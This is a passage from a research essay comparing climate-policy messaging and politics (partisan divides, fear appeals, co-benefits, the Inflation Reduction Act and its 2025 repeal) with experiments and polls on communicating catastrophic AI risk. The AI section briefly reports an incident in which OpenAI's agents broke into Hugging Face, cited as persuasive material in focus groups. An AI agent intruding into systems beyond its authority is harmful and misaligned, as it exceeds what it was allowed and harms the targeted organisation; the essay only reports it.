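Neither cultural cognition nor solution aversion explains why the division grew when it did. In Gallup polls from the late 1990s, just under half of each party's supporters said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans, so most of the gap came from Democrats becoming convinced. By 2020, according to the Pew Research Center, 78% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans wanted climate change to be a top priority for the government. These shifts were too fast to reflect a change in people's basic values, but a party's position can change that quickly.

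The timing of the public divide is consistent with political conflict as a cause. In autumn 1997, before the Kyoto negotiations, the Clinton administration campaigned to raise concern about warming, while opponents campaigned against the treaty. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after these campaigns. Average opinion had hardly changed, but the views of strong Democrats and strong Republicans had moved apart.

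Robert Brulle and colleagues combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 and found that party leaders' statements and votes, together with the state of the economy, explained changes in public concern about climate change better than extreme weather or new scientific information did. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that Democratic politicians' warnings were much more common in news coverage than Republican denials. They think many Republican voters became sceptical in reaction to the Democrats, which would mean that some warnings increased the division.

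Politicians also follow their voters, so these studies can't fully separate cause from effect, but experiments can. Leaf Van Boven and colleagues described the same climate policies to some people as Democratic proposals and to others as Republican ones. Supporters of both parties preferred the policies attributed to their own party, and the party label affected their views more than the content of the policy did.

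Organised opposition gave Republican politicians reasons to doubt the science. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spent years publicising uncertainty about warming, and in 2002 the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to make the lack of scientific certainty a main part of their case. Nobody knows how many minds this changed, but an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues suggests how publicising doubt works. When people read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming, they raised their estimates of that agreement by about 20 percentage points. When people also read a petition claiming that thousands of American scientists disagreed, the gain almost disappeared.

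The division is also unusually wide in the United States. Matthew Hornsey and colleagues compared 25 countries in 2018 and found that the link between conservatism and climate scepticism was strongest there. They found no reliable link in about three-quarters of the countries. The link tended to be stronger in countries with high emissions per person, where industry has more to lose from climate policy. The countries differ in many other ways, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that conservatives everywhere find climate science threatening.

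British MPs passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008, but the Conservative leadership has since promised to repeal it. If voters take cues from their party's leaders as much as the American evidence suggests, Conservative voters should become more sceptical about climate change over the next few years.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

Many campaigners have heard that frightening people about the climate makes them stop listening. The main source of this claim is *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), in which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer reasoned that people who think the world is basically just would find it hard to accept that innocent people will suffer from climate change, and might reject the science instead.

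In one experiment on dire messages about global warming, 97 students (Blackman, 2011) read articles containing the same facts from the IPCC. Half the articles then ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions (Association for Psychological Science, *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*). Students who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical after the apocalyptic ending and less sceptical after the hopeful one. The researchers concluded from a second experiment that strengthening people's belief in a just world made them more sceptical, but this experiment had only 45 volunteers, recruited through Craigslist (Resilience, *Dire messages about global warming can backfire, new study shows*).

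Samples this small can reliably detect only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers need about 1,570 people in each group. Feinberg and Willer later agreed that the original studies were underpowered and, with two others, proposed new versions with 6,860 people (*The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). The first experiment also changed two things at once. The apocalyptic article contained more frightening news and offered no solution, and either difference could have made readers sceptical.

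Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported in 2009 that frightening images got people's attention and made climate change seem important, but often left them feeling helpless or detached. Their interviews and group exercises in England are useful evidence about how people react to pictures of disaster, but the groups were small and the studies didn't measure whether anyone's support for policy changed.

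Research on health messages has found fear more effective. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from 127 articles and found that frightening messages generally persuaded people, particularly when they also told people what to do. But one person can do little about the climate, unlike a smoker, who can lower his own risk of cancer by quitting.

The largest climate experiment helps to explain why both sides of this argument can find evidence. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries and measured four outcomes:

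| Outcome | Average in the sample | Most effective approach | Gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | 86 out of 100 | Making it feel closer in time and place | 2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | 72 out of 100 | Writing a letter to a future generation | 2.6% |
| Willingness to share information online | 57% | A "doom and gloom" message | 12.1% |
| Effort to plant trees | 5.2 pages out of 8 | None | None |

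For the last outcome, people could complete up to eight pages of tedious number-checking, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

The frightening message was by far the most effective at making people willing to share information, even among sceptics. But it reduced the effort people put into planting trees, and it lowered support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change or were unsure about it. Campaigners who measured only sharing would think the message was a great success. The information people were asked to share was a fact about eating less meat and dairy, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe themselves spread well.

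The tree-planting result may partly reflect impatience. The messages that reduced planting also took the longest to read or complete, which may have left people little time for the task. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, five of the 11 messages increased planting, but the frightening one did not.

The average gains in belief and policy support were small, partly because most people already believed in climate change and couldn't score much higher. Messages about belief worked best on people who were unsure, while most messages about policy had little effect on sceptics. In a linked study, academics predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the public did, but neither group could predict the effects on tree planting. This gives campaigners reason to doubt their intuitions about which warnings move people to act.

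### Generals, Republicans and patriots

If people judge a warning partly by who gives it, conservatives might listen to a general or a fellow Republican. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested this outside the laboratory by showing online advertisements for a month to people in two competitive congressional districts. The speakers included Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman, and a retired air force general. Republicans in those districts became several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it does harm. This is some of the best evidence for choosing the right messenger, though it concerns beliefs and not votes. An experiment by Salil Benegal and Lyle Scruggs found that corrections of climate misinformation worked best when they came from Republicans, who were speaking against their party's usual position.

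The subject of a warning has a less clear effect than the speaker does. In 2012 Teresa Myers and colleagues gave about 1,100 Americans articles that presented climate change as a threat to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to make people hopeful. The security article seemed to anger people who already dismissed climate change. Five years earlier, the retired officers who called climate change a "threat multiplier" had persuaded Congress to change military planning, so an argument can persuade officials and still annoy part of the public.

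Attempts to appeal to conservative values have also produced conflicting results. A 2016 study found that patriotic and moral language made conservatives more favourable to environmental action. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this finding, published in 2026, which failed. But similar language had some success in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans and measured their readiness to take part in campaigning, politics and fundraising. A message about keeping America's natural places pure and sacred raised Republicans' financial support for climate action by about 7 percentage points. Most of the other messages had limited effects on Republicans.

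Across the whole sample, the message with the most consistent effects described successful campaigns and the pleasure of taking part in them. It raised public campaigning by 10 points and political action by 6. A message that combined fear and injustice with solutions did less well, and one about leaders of both parties supporting climate action did not come first on any measure. Writing to a future generation, the best exercise for policy support in the 2024 study, had only modest success in the 2026 study, which measured different outcomes. This again suggests that no message is best for every purpose.

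It is unclear how long any of these effects last. Goldwert and colleagues contacted people again two weeks later, but only a quarter replied, too few to tell.

### What reaches legislators

Nearly all of these experiments tested members of the public, and it is uncertain how their answers affect votes in Congress. Goldwert and colleagues asked people to write to their representatives, then delivered the letters. In the control group, 41% wrote one. A message calling environmental protection patriotic raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would bring the share to about 47%. But the researchers did not find out whether any representative read the letters or voted differently.

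Such letters could in principle correct officials' misjudgment of public opinion. Goldwert and colleagues cite research showing that officials underestimate their constituents' support for clean energy, partly because they hear more often from conservatives and interest groups. But a Republican who learned that most people in her district supported climate policy might still vote against it, because a small number of committed party members can decide whether she keeps her seat. Taylor's private sympathisers in Congress were afraid of losing a primary, and the voters they feared are among the people these messages have persuaded least.

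## Why did climate laws come to be sold as jobs and industry?

Politicians can also promote climate laws without mentioning catastrophe. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. It would have set a falling limit on American emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. President Obama said it would create "green jobs", and its supporters used the slogan "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security". The Senate leader, Harry Reid, gave up on the bill in July 2010 because no similar bill could pass the Senate.

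### Why the 2009 bill failed

In *Naming the Problem* (2013), Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, compared the climate bill with Obama's health reform, which became law in March 2010. Health reform was just as sweeping and passed during the same recession that many environmentalists blamed for their defeat. Others blamed Obama for not leading, but Skocpol heard a nearly identical complaint from people who had worked on health reform.

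The Senate's rules are a better explanation, because most bills there need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Democrats and their independent allies briefly held exactly 60 seats, and all 60 voted for health reform. They would not all have voted for cap-and-trade, because several came from states that produced coal or oil or burned a lot of coal for electricity. In the House, 44 Democrats had opposed the bill, and it would have failed without eight Republican votes. Senate Republicans who had once backed similar bills, such as John McCain, did not support this one. Under simple majority rule, Democrats could have lost ten of their own senators and still passed the bill.

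Skocpol placed more blame on weak public pressure. The bill's main backers, an alliance of large companies and environmental groups, bargained over its details in private and spent money on advertising. Health reformers had built a network that reached into states and towns. When Tea Party protesters confronted members of Congress in August 2009, the climate bill had few organised supporters outside Washington. The comparison is a little unfair, since it is easier to organise people around health insurance than around a permit market. Skocpol also blamed the Republican Party's move to the right, which Grist considered the root of the failure.

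After the bill's defeat, consultants advised environmentalists to talk even more about jobs, health and foreign oil, and to avoid mentioning global warming and catastrophe. This was odd advice, because the bill's supporters had just tried that. They had promised jobs in their slogan, but the bill worked by making fossil fuels more expensive, and opponents could easily point that out.

### Carrots before sticks

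Some political scientists concluded that governments should change who gains from climate policy, as well as how they describe it. Suppose a carbon price costs 50,000 coal workers $20,000 each and benefits 300 million other people by $10 each. The total gain is three times the total loss, but the coal workers will organise against the policy and hardly anyone else will notice it. With a subsidy for clean energy factories, taxpayers lose only a few dollars each, while the factories' owners and workers gain enough to have a strong reason to defend it.

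In a 2015 article in *Science*, Jonas Meckling and colleagues recommended starting with such subsidies. E&E News quotes their summary, "Carrots buy sticks", meaning that new green industries would help pass tougher rules on polluters. They acknowledged that subsidies may look less efficient than a carbon price, according to *How to beat the climate crisis*, a University of California summary published by CITRIS. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, calls the process a "green spiral" and says it requires a lasting coalition across party lines.

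The theory differs from the usual explanation for weak climate policy, which is that each country leaves the work to others. Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argued that the evidence for such free-riding is weak, and that conflict at home between winners and losers explains more. If free-riding were the main problem, they reasoned, governments would base their policies on what others did, and would do little without a treaty to restrain free-riders. They found that governments had set policies regardless of what others did, and had acted even without such a treaty.

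Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that standard models of free-riding don't predict either of these things. For example, if a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage worldwide and $10 of it in one country, a selfish government there should spend up to $10 to avoid emitting a tonne, with or without a treaty and whatever other countries do. It is still free-riding, because it ignores the other $90 of damage. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that the evidence was still missing.

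Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right about the logic, so the record can't rule out free-riding. But domestic conflict better explains the climate bill's defeat in the Senate in 2010. China's emissions were the same for every senator, so they can't explain why Democrats from coal states were much harder to persuade than Democrats from California.

### From the Green New Deal to the Inflation Reduction Act

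In February 2019 Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Ed Markey, who had co-written the 2009 bill, proposed a Green New Deal. Their non-binding resolution opened with the dangers of warming above 2°C, including mass migration and the loss of nearly all coral reefs. It gave these dangers as the reason for a ten-year national programme of clean energy and infrastructure, with guaranteed jobs as a large part. The Senate rejected the resolution 57–0, with most Democrats declining to vote either way.

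The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 used much more cautious language. Joe Biden called climate change an existential threat in a speech that July. A week later Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia, agreed to a bill named after inflation. He had rejected a larger bill the previous December, partly because he feared it would raise prices. Biden later said he regretted the name because the law had more to do with economic growth than with inflation.

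The law provided roughly $370 billion for energy and climate over ten years, by its sponsors' count. About $270 billion of this was tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars, home improvements and factories, and the rest was grants, loans and other spending. Senate procedure was one reason for this design. Budget bills need only a simple majority but can contain little except taxes and spending, so Democrats could not include a national cap on emissions. They could have included a carbon tax, but Manchin opposed one. The law's only real penalty was a charge on methane leaks from oil and gas facilities.

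The tax credits in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act were designed to create jobs as well as cut emissions. Developers of large solar projects could recover 30% of their costs if they paid local prevailing wages and trained apprentices, but only 6% if they didn't. Buyers of a new electric car got a credit only if the car was assembled in North America. Rules like these make each tonne of avoided emissions more expensive, and a government that cared only about warming would have left them out. The law also required the government to offer new oil and gas leases before it could lease land or seabed for wind and solar power. Like most budget laws, it had no preamble about the danger of climate change.

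The EU has used both catastrophe and economic arguments for its climate policies. The European Commission presented its Green Deal in December 2019, two weeks after the European Parliament declared a climate emergency, and called it a "growth strategy". The European Climate Law of 2021, which made net zero by 2050 binding, begins by citing the "existential threat" of climate change. The industrial plans came later, largely in response to Chinese factories and American subsidies. The Net-Zero Industry Act of 2024 aims for European factories to supply at least 40% of the clean technology the EU needs each year by 2030, and the Clean Industrial Deal of 2025 is mainly about competitiveness. The EU added these incentives to the carbon pricing it had used since 2005.

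### Tests of co-benefits

Researchers call the other gains from climate policy, such as jobs or cleaner air, co-benefits. *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (Bain, Milfont and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 6,196 people, mostly students, in 24 countries. The survey asked them to imagine their country after it had acted on climate change and say what would be better or worse. It then measured how willing they were to act, for example by voting for green politicians or donating part of a possible prize.

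People who expected climate action to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act. Among those who believed climate change was real, these expectations were linked to willingness to act about as strongly as the view that climate change is important. The link was similar among the 908 people who doubted that climate change was real. Expecting less pollution and disease, the benefits campaigners mention most often, had the weakest link.

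In *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) reported two experiments with about 1,700 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read a justification of climate policy based on reducing climate risk, the economy, community or health, then measured support for the policy and willingness to act. The choice of justification made no clear difference, even among sceptics. Bernauer and McGrath advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification for climate policy.

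The two studies asked different questions. Bain and colleagues measured beliefs that people already held, and they acknowledge that a correlation doesn't show what caused what. Someone who already likes climate policy may well assume it will also create jobs. Bernauer and McGrath varied what people read, so they could test cause and effect, but only for a short text.

Both results could be correct. If a text strengthened readers' belief in economic benefits by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of belief added 0.3 standard deviations of support, the text would raise support by only 0.03 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 17,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

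Neither study tested the theory behind the Inflation Reduction Act, which depends on people actually getting a factory or a tax credit. Congress provided a test of that theory in 2025.

### The repeal of 2025

Before the 2024 election, Neil Chatterjee, a former Republican energy regulator, wrote, with reason, that the solar credit would be safe even if his party won. By March 2025, Republicans represented 18 of the 20 congressional districts that had gained most from clean energy investment since the law passed, according to Grist. That month, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking for restraint in changing the credits. Some of them defended the credits again in May, saying the credits supported energy independence, manufacturing, jobs and affordable power, according to pv magazine USA's *House Republicans warn electricity costs will rise* (2025).

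Two weeks later the House voted 215–214 for a tax and spending bill that would end most of the credits early. All 18 of those Republicans voted for it, as did 20 of the 21 who had signed the March letter. Any one of them could have defeated it by voting no. Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs related to the law, said the bill would deliver the agenda Georgians had voted for, according to Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*.

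The final version passed the Senate 51–50 and the House 218–214. pv magazine names only two House Republicans who opposed it, Thomas Massie and Brian Fitzpatrick. Fitzpatrick mainly objected to its cuts to Medicaid, the health programme for the poor. President Trump, who called Democratic climate spending the "Green New Scam", signed the bill on 4 July.

The table shows what happened to the main credits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025):

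| Credit | Under the 2025 law |
|---|---|
| New wind and solar power | Only for projects that start construction by 4 July 2026 or produce power by the end of 2027 |
| Other new zero-emission power, including nuclear | Full credit if construction begins before 2033 |
| Existing nuclear plants | Continues |
| Carbon capture | Continues, with about 40% more for carbon that companies reuse |
| Clean energy manufacturing | Continues at about half the expected cost, and now also covers coal for steelmaking |
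| Clean fuels, including biofuels | Continues to 2029 instead of 2027 |
| Hydrogen | Construction must begin before 2028 instead of 2033 |
| Electric vehicles | Ended on 30 September 2025 |
| Home solar panels and efficiency improvements | Ended at the end of 2025 |

Most of the credits that survived went to industries with Republican allies, such as nuclear power, oil companies that capture carbon, and farmers who grow crops for fuel. Households fared worst. Nearly 488,000 people claimed the credit for new electric cars in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, but they weren't organised, and most had already received the money. Solar and wind companies were organised and had built in Republican districts, but they still lost, although the final law gave new projects a year to start construction, up from 60 days in the House version.

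So an industry's investment protected its tax credit only if the party in power already liked the industry. Grist suggests several reasons why investment didn't save the other credits. Many projects were years from completion, and most voters knew little about the law. In a 2024 poll, only 21% of adults thought that tax credits for electric cars were helpful to people like them. Some Republicans from high-tax states accepted the repeal in exchange for raising the limit on deductions for state and local taxes from $10,000 to $40,000.

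This was a hard test, because the law was less than three years old and Republicans could not save the credits without voting against Trump's tax cuts. The 2010 health reform narrowly survived a repeal attempt in 2017, when it was seven years old and millions of people relied on it for insurance. A separate vote on the energy credits in 2030 might have gone differently.

The carrots also failed to buy sticks in time. The same bill postponed the methane charge until 2034.

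Three days after signing the law, Trump ordered the Treasury to strictly enforce the new limits on wind and solar tax credits, according to EY (2025). Electric car sales reached a record just before their tax credit ended, then fell sharply. Companies cancelled more than $20 billion of planned clean energy projects in 2025, though some blamed tariffs and weak demand. The construction deadline for wind and solar passed in July 2026.

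Democrats have since talked less about jobs and more about electricity bills. In November 2025, Democrats who campaigned on power prices won the governorships of New Jersey and Virginia and two seats on Georgia's utility regulator, though the president's party often does badly in such elections anyway. Axios' *Clean energy's political test looms now that Trump bill is law* (2025) describes the November 2026 midterms as the next test. Republicans who asked the Senate to soften the bill hold many of the seats that Democrats are targeting.

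### Did catastrophe supply the motive and jobs the votes?

Good evidence supports the first half of this view. The environmental leaders Skocpol interviewed regarded warming as an overriding crisis even while promoting green jobs. The Green New Deal's sponsors, Biden and the drafters of the European Climate Law all described severe danger. But they treated the danger as real and present, and did not argue from low or unknown probabilities. Ordinary climate science seems to have motivated them more than Weitzman's argument did.

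The second half is only partly right. Talk of jobs won no Republican votes in 2022, and nearly all the Democrats who voted for the law already wanted climate action. It may have helped persuade Manchin, whose vote was decisive in an evenly divided Senate, but he also secured oil and gas leasing and a smaller bill. In 2009 the same talk failed to persuade coal-state Democrats to support a bill that would hurt their states' industries. The laws won votes mostly through their content, including who paid and what holdouts got in return.

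Climate campaigners also object to this approach because a climate law small enough to pass Congress may do too little to slow warming. Bill McKibben made this argument in Grist, in a reply to Skocpol, and contrasted climate law with health reform, where half a reform still helps people. His objection applies to the Inflation Reduction Act too. Even before the repeal, most modellers expected the law to leave the United States short of its 2030 target.

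Promoting the credits as local investment also made them easy to trade for something else a district wanted, such as a larger tax deduction. Warnings of catastrophe probably would not have protected the credits better. Republicans held the deciding votes, and even those who defended the credits in May 2025 cited energy, jobs and prices.

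## What has moved public opinion about catastrophic AI risk?

Climate campaigners argued for years about whether to lead with catastrophe or with jobs, and AI-risk campaigners are now having the same argument. They can consult a few experiments, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, though several come from groups that want to mobilise the public.

### Do extinction warnings crowd out other worries?

Some critics think that talk of human extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased hiring decisions. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about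 its benefits.

The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Participants still worried much more about bias and job losses than about the end of humanity, according to *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release from the researchers' own university, the University of Zurich.

These are the largest experiments on the subject, and they are good evidence that readers can worry about extinction and AI bias at the same time. But they don't rule out distraction in other settings. A legislative committee, for example, has time for only a few hearings a year, so hearings on extinction could still displace hearings on bias even if voters care about both.

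### Which harms make people want to act?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. They work for the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, which both want stronger AI policy, and for Blue State, a campaign agency. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

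Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about extinction ranked last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Those about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

This method ranks messages well but can't show how much they differ in effect. Suppose 32% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 30% after reading about extinction. If everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, they would choose it every time, just as they would if the extinction message persuaded nobody. The survey also didn't give people a petition to sign. And with only three messages per theme, one badly worded message could pull down a theme's average, as happened with mental health, where a message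 about an AI therapist did very badly.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the result to people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. They admit that nobody has tested these explanations for AI. They also note that far more people searched online for "AI regulation" after news reports in August 2025 about a teenager's suicide than after any well-known extinction warning.

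In a trial published in March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, gave 3,467 British adults texts about eleven harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the lab's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Participants could also sign a real petition for AI regulation, and more than a quarter did.

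The index shows only the order of the harms, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that arguments about extinction recruit one-seventh as many people as arguments about the environment. We also can't tell from the total number of signatures which texts produced them. If each person read about one harm and the groups were equal in size, each group had about 315 people. The signing rates of two groups would then need to differ by about seven percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

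The lab aims to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners can use immediately, according to its Manifund funding application, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. The lab's recent funders included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund.

Both studies rank extinction at the bottom but differ on jobs. A remark in the American study may explain the difference. People in its focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. People can therefore find a message about jobs compelling in a survey without being moved to write to a legislator.

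Protests and petitions provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. The campaign group PauseAI drew about 300 people to its largest protest yet in London in February 2026. A petition against one proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. Signing takes much less effort than marching, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but people who live near a building site clearly understand what they stand to lose without having it explained.

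The AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng objects to this kind of research in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, apparently with the British trial in mind. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but not organisations that search for whatever message will turn the public against AI. He thinks this could lead to bad regulation, as he believes happened with nuclear power. Ng has a commercial interest in fewer rules, and every political campaign tests its messages. But his complaint would be fair if the British results tempted someone who fears extinction, and thinks data centres do little environmental harm, to campaign on the environment because it scored 100. That person would be misleading the public.

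### What makes people believe in the danger?

Other studies measured belief instead of willingness to act, and in these, warnings of catastrophe did better.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

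The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people in the analysis didn't change their answer at all. Those who knew little about the subject moved most:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
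|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience was far from typical. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, although that question didn't ask them to assume that companies would be unimpeded. The analysis excludes about half of the roughly 180 people present because they didn't complete both surveys. Those who did had just listened to a speaker who wanted them to give a higher number and who then helped write the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems. The result shows that an hour of argument can influence curious newcomers, at least immediately afterward.

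Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had no such stake in the outcome. Their paper, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it, and found that it made little or no immediate difference. To check that a single reading session could change opinions at all, they gave a separate group excerpts from three published articles about AI catastrophe, one of which compared AI with nuclear weapons. The American and South Korean governments helped fund the work.

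The 97 people who read this "doomsday" packet came away with a much worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The Bayes factor was about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times more likely if opinion had changed than if it hadn't. Readers also had less faith in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. But the evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed their views about humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to catastrophe.

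Only the result for society is reliable. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing and loss of control before and after the reading, which could partly explain why the answers changed. Still, the packet made people think worse of AI in general without clearly persuading them of its central claim.

Other evidence suggests that people find a catastrophe easier to believe when they can see how it would happen. In the Social Change Lab trial, reading about AI in warfare raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Vivid details also seem to help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every story about harm from AI raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than stories about statistics.

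A real incident may be even more persuasive. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing company Engagious, reports two rounds of focus groups in which American conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. In July, participants heard that people should worry because the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the account had a "sizable persuasive effect".

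Engagious had changed other parts of the script too. It dropped a claim that AI makes people stupid, which had done badly, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Its summary gives neither the number of participants nor the client. It also describes the competing pro-AI script's arguments as weak, so the safety script may not have been tested against strong arguments. The finding is plausible but needs a randomised test.

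### Why these results can all be true

An argument can raise belief in a danger and still be a poor way to recruit people. Suppose 1,000 people read a text about extinction and another 1,000 read one about jobs. The extinction text convinces 150 people who hadn't believed in the danger, and one in 20 of them signs a petition, which adds about eight signatures. The jobs text convinces nobody, but it prompts one in 20 of the 500 readers who were already worried to sign, which adds 25. A researcher who measured only belief would favour the extinction text, even though the jobs text produced more signatures.

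The studies also differed greatly in how much argument people heard or read. Respondents in the American message survey saw one-sentence slogans, whereas the Harvard audience heard an hour of explanation and objections. One sentence can remind people of a fear about their jobs, but it can hardly explain why a machine might escape human control. The low scores for extinction are therefore good evidence about slogans and weaker evidence about lectures or books.

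Emotions may matter too. In the British trial, people who felt angry were more likely to act, but people who felt anxious were not. Readers can be angry with a company that fires its staff or builds a data centre next door, but the prospect of extinction may only frighten them. This fits the large climate experiment, in which the gloomiest message made people share information but put less effort into planting trees.

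The gap between attitudes and action also appears on issues other than AI risk. In two experiments, almost 14,800 people talked with AI chatbots that tried to persuade them on various subjects. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by up to about 20 percentage points, but success in changing attitudes didn't predict success in changing behaviour. Campaigners who want signatures therefore have to measure them directly rather than infer them from changes in attitude.

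### Has fear of losing control fallen?

Some advocates say that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, and conclude that extinction warnings have failed. They attribute the figures to the Seismic Foundation.

Seismic's survey can't show a change in concern by itself, because it was conducted only once, in June 2025, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Trippenbach and Scala, who both work for Seismic, cite it alongside a 2023 British government survey as evidence that concern is "holding steady" at around 60%. The two surveys used different questions and covered different sets of countries, so they are weak evidence of stability, but they provide no evidence that concern fell by almost half.

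Comparing polls with different wording can easily produce a false trend. Wilson cites two similar polls. In a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities, 22% of Americans thought it moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. In a YouGov poll, 44% thought extinction very or somewhat likely. Plotting these figures as a trend would make belief appear to double or halve, depending on which poll came first.

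The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. In Britain, the think tank IPPR describes public concern about AI as rising sharply, and the research programme RAi UK reports from a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults that people are becoming more cautious. None of these findings is specifically about losing control of AI, but it would be surprising if that fear had collapsed while general worry held steady or grew.

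It is too early to tell whether the incidents of summer 2026 changed national opinion. The British survey predates them, and the Engagious focus groups can't measure national opinion as a poll would. If most Americans are as unfamiliar with the Hugging Face attack as those participants were, it can't have changed many minds yet.

### Is AI risk partisan yet?

Among American voters, it mostly isn't. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute favours AI safety rules, and it recruited respondents from online panels that people choose to join. Some of the results were:

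| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI systems need a guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% |
| Loss of control is a serious risk and Congress should ensure it is addressed | 87% | 82% |
| Companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | 84% | 83% |
| Mandatory safety standards are better than no regulation | 82% | 77% |
| The government should test the most capable models for national security risks | 56% | 65% |
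| The United States should restrict AI exports to its adversaries | 61% | 72% |

The survey included about 339 Republicans. If it had a similar number of Democrats, gaps of up to about seven points in the first four rows could be due to chance. The widest gap in the survey was on exports, where Republicans wanted more government action than Democrats did.

The high percentages are less impressive than the small gaps. The second row asks about two things at once, so someone who thinks Congress should look into the matter but doubts the danger cannot answer accurately. People also tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. When the institute made voters choose between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, 65% chose required review.

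Poll answers also depend on which alternatives are offered. Voters preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. Most voters seem to want some control but have no firm view about which kind.

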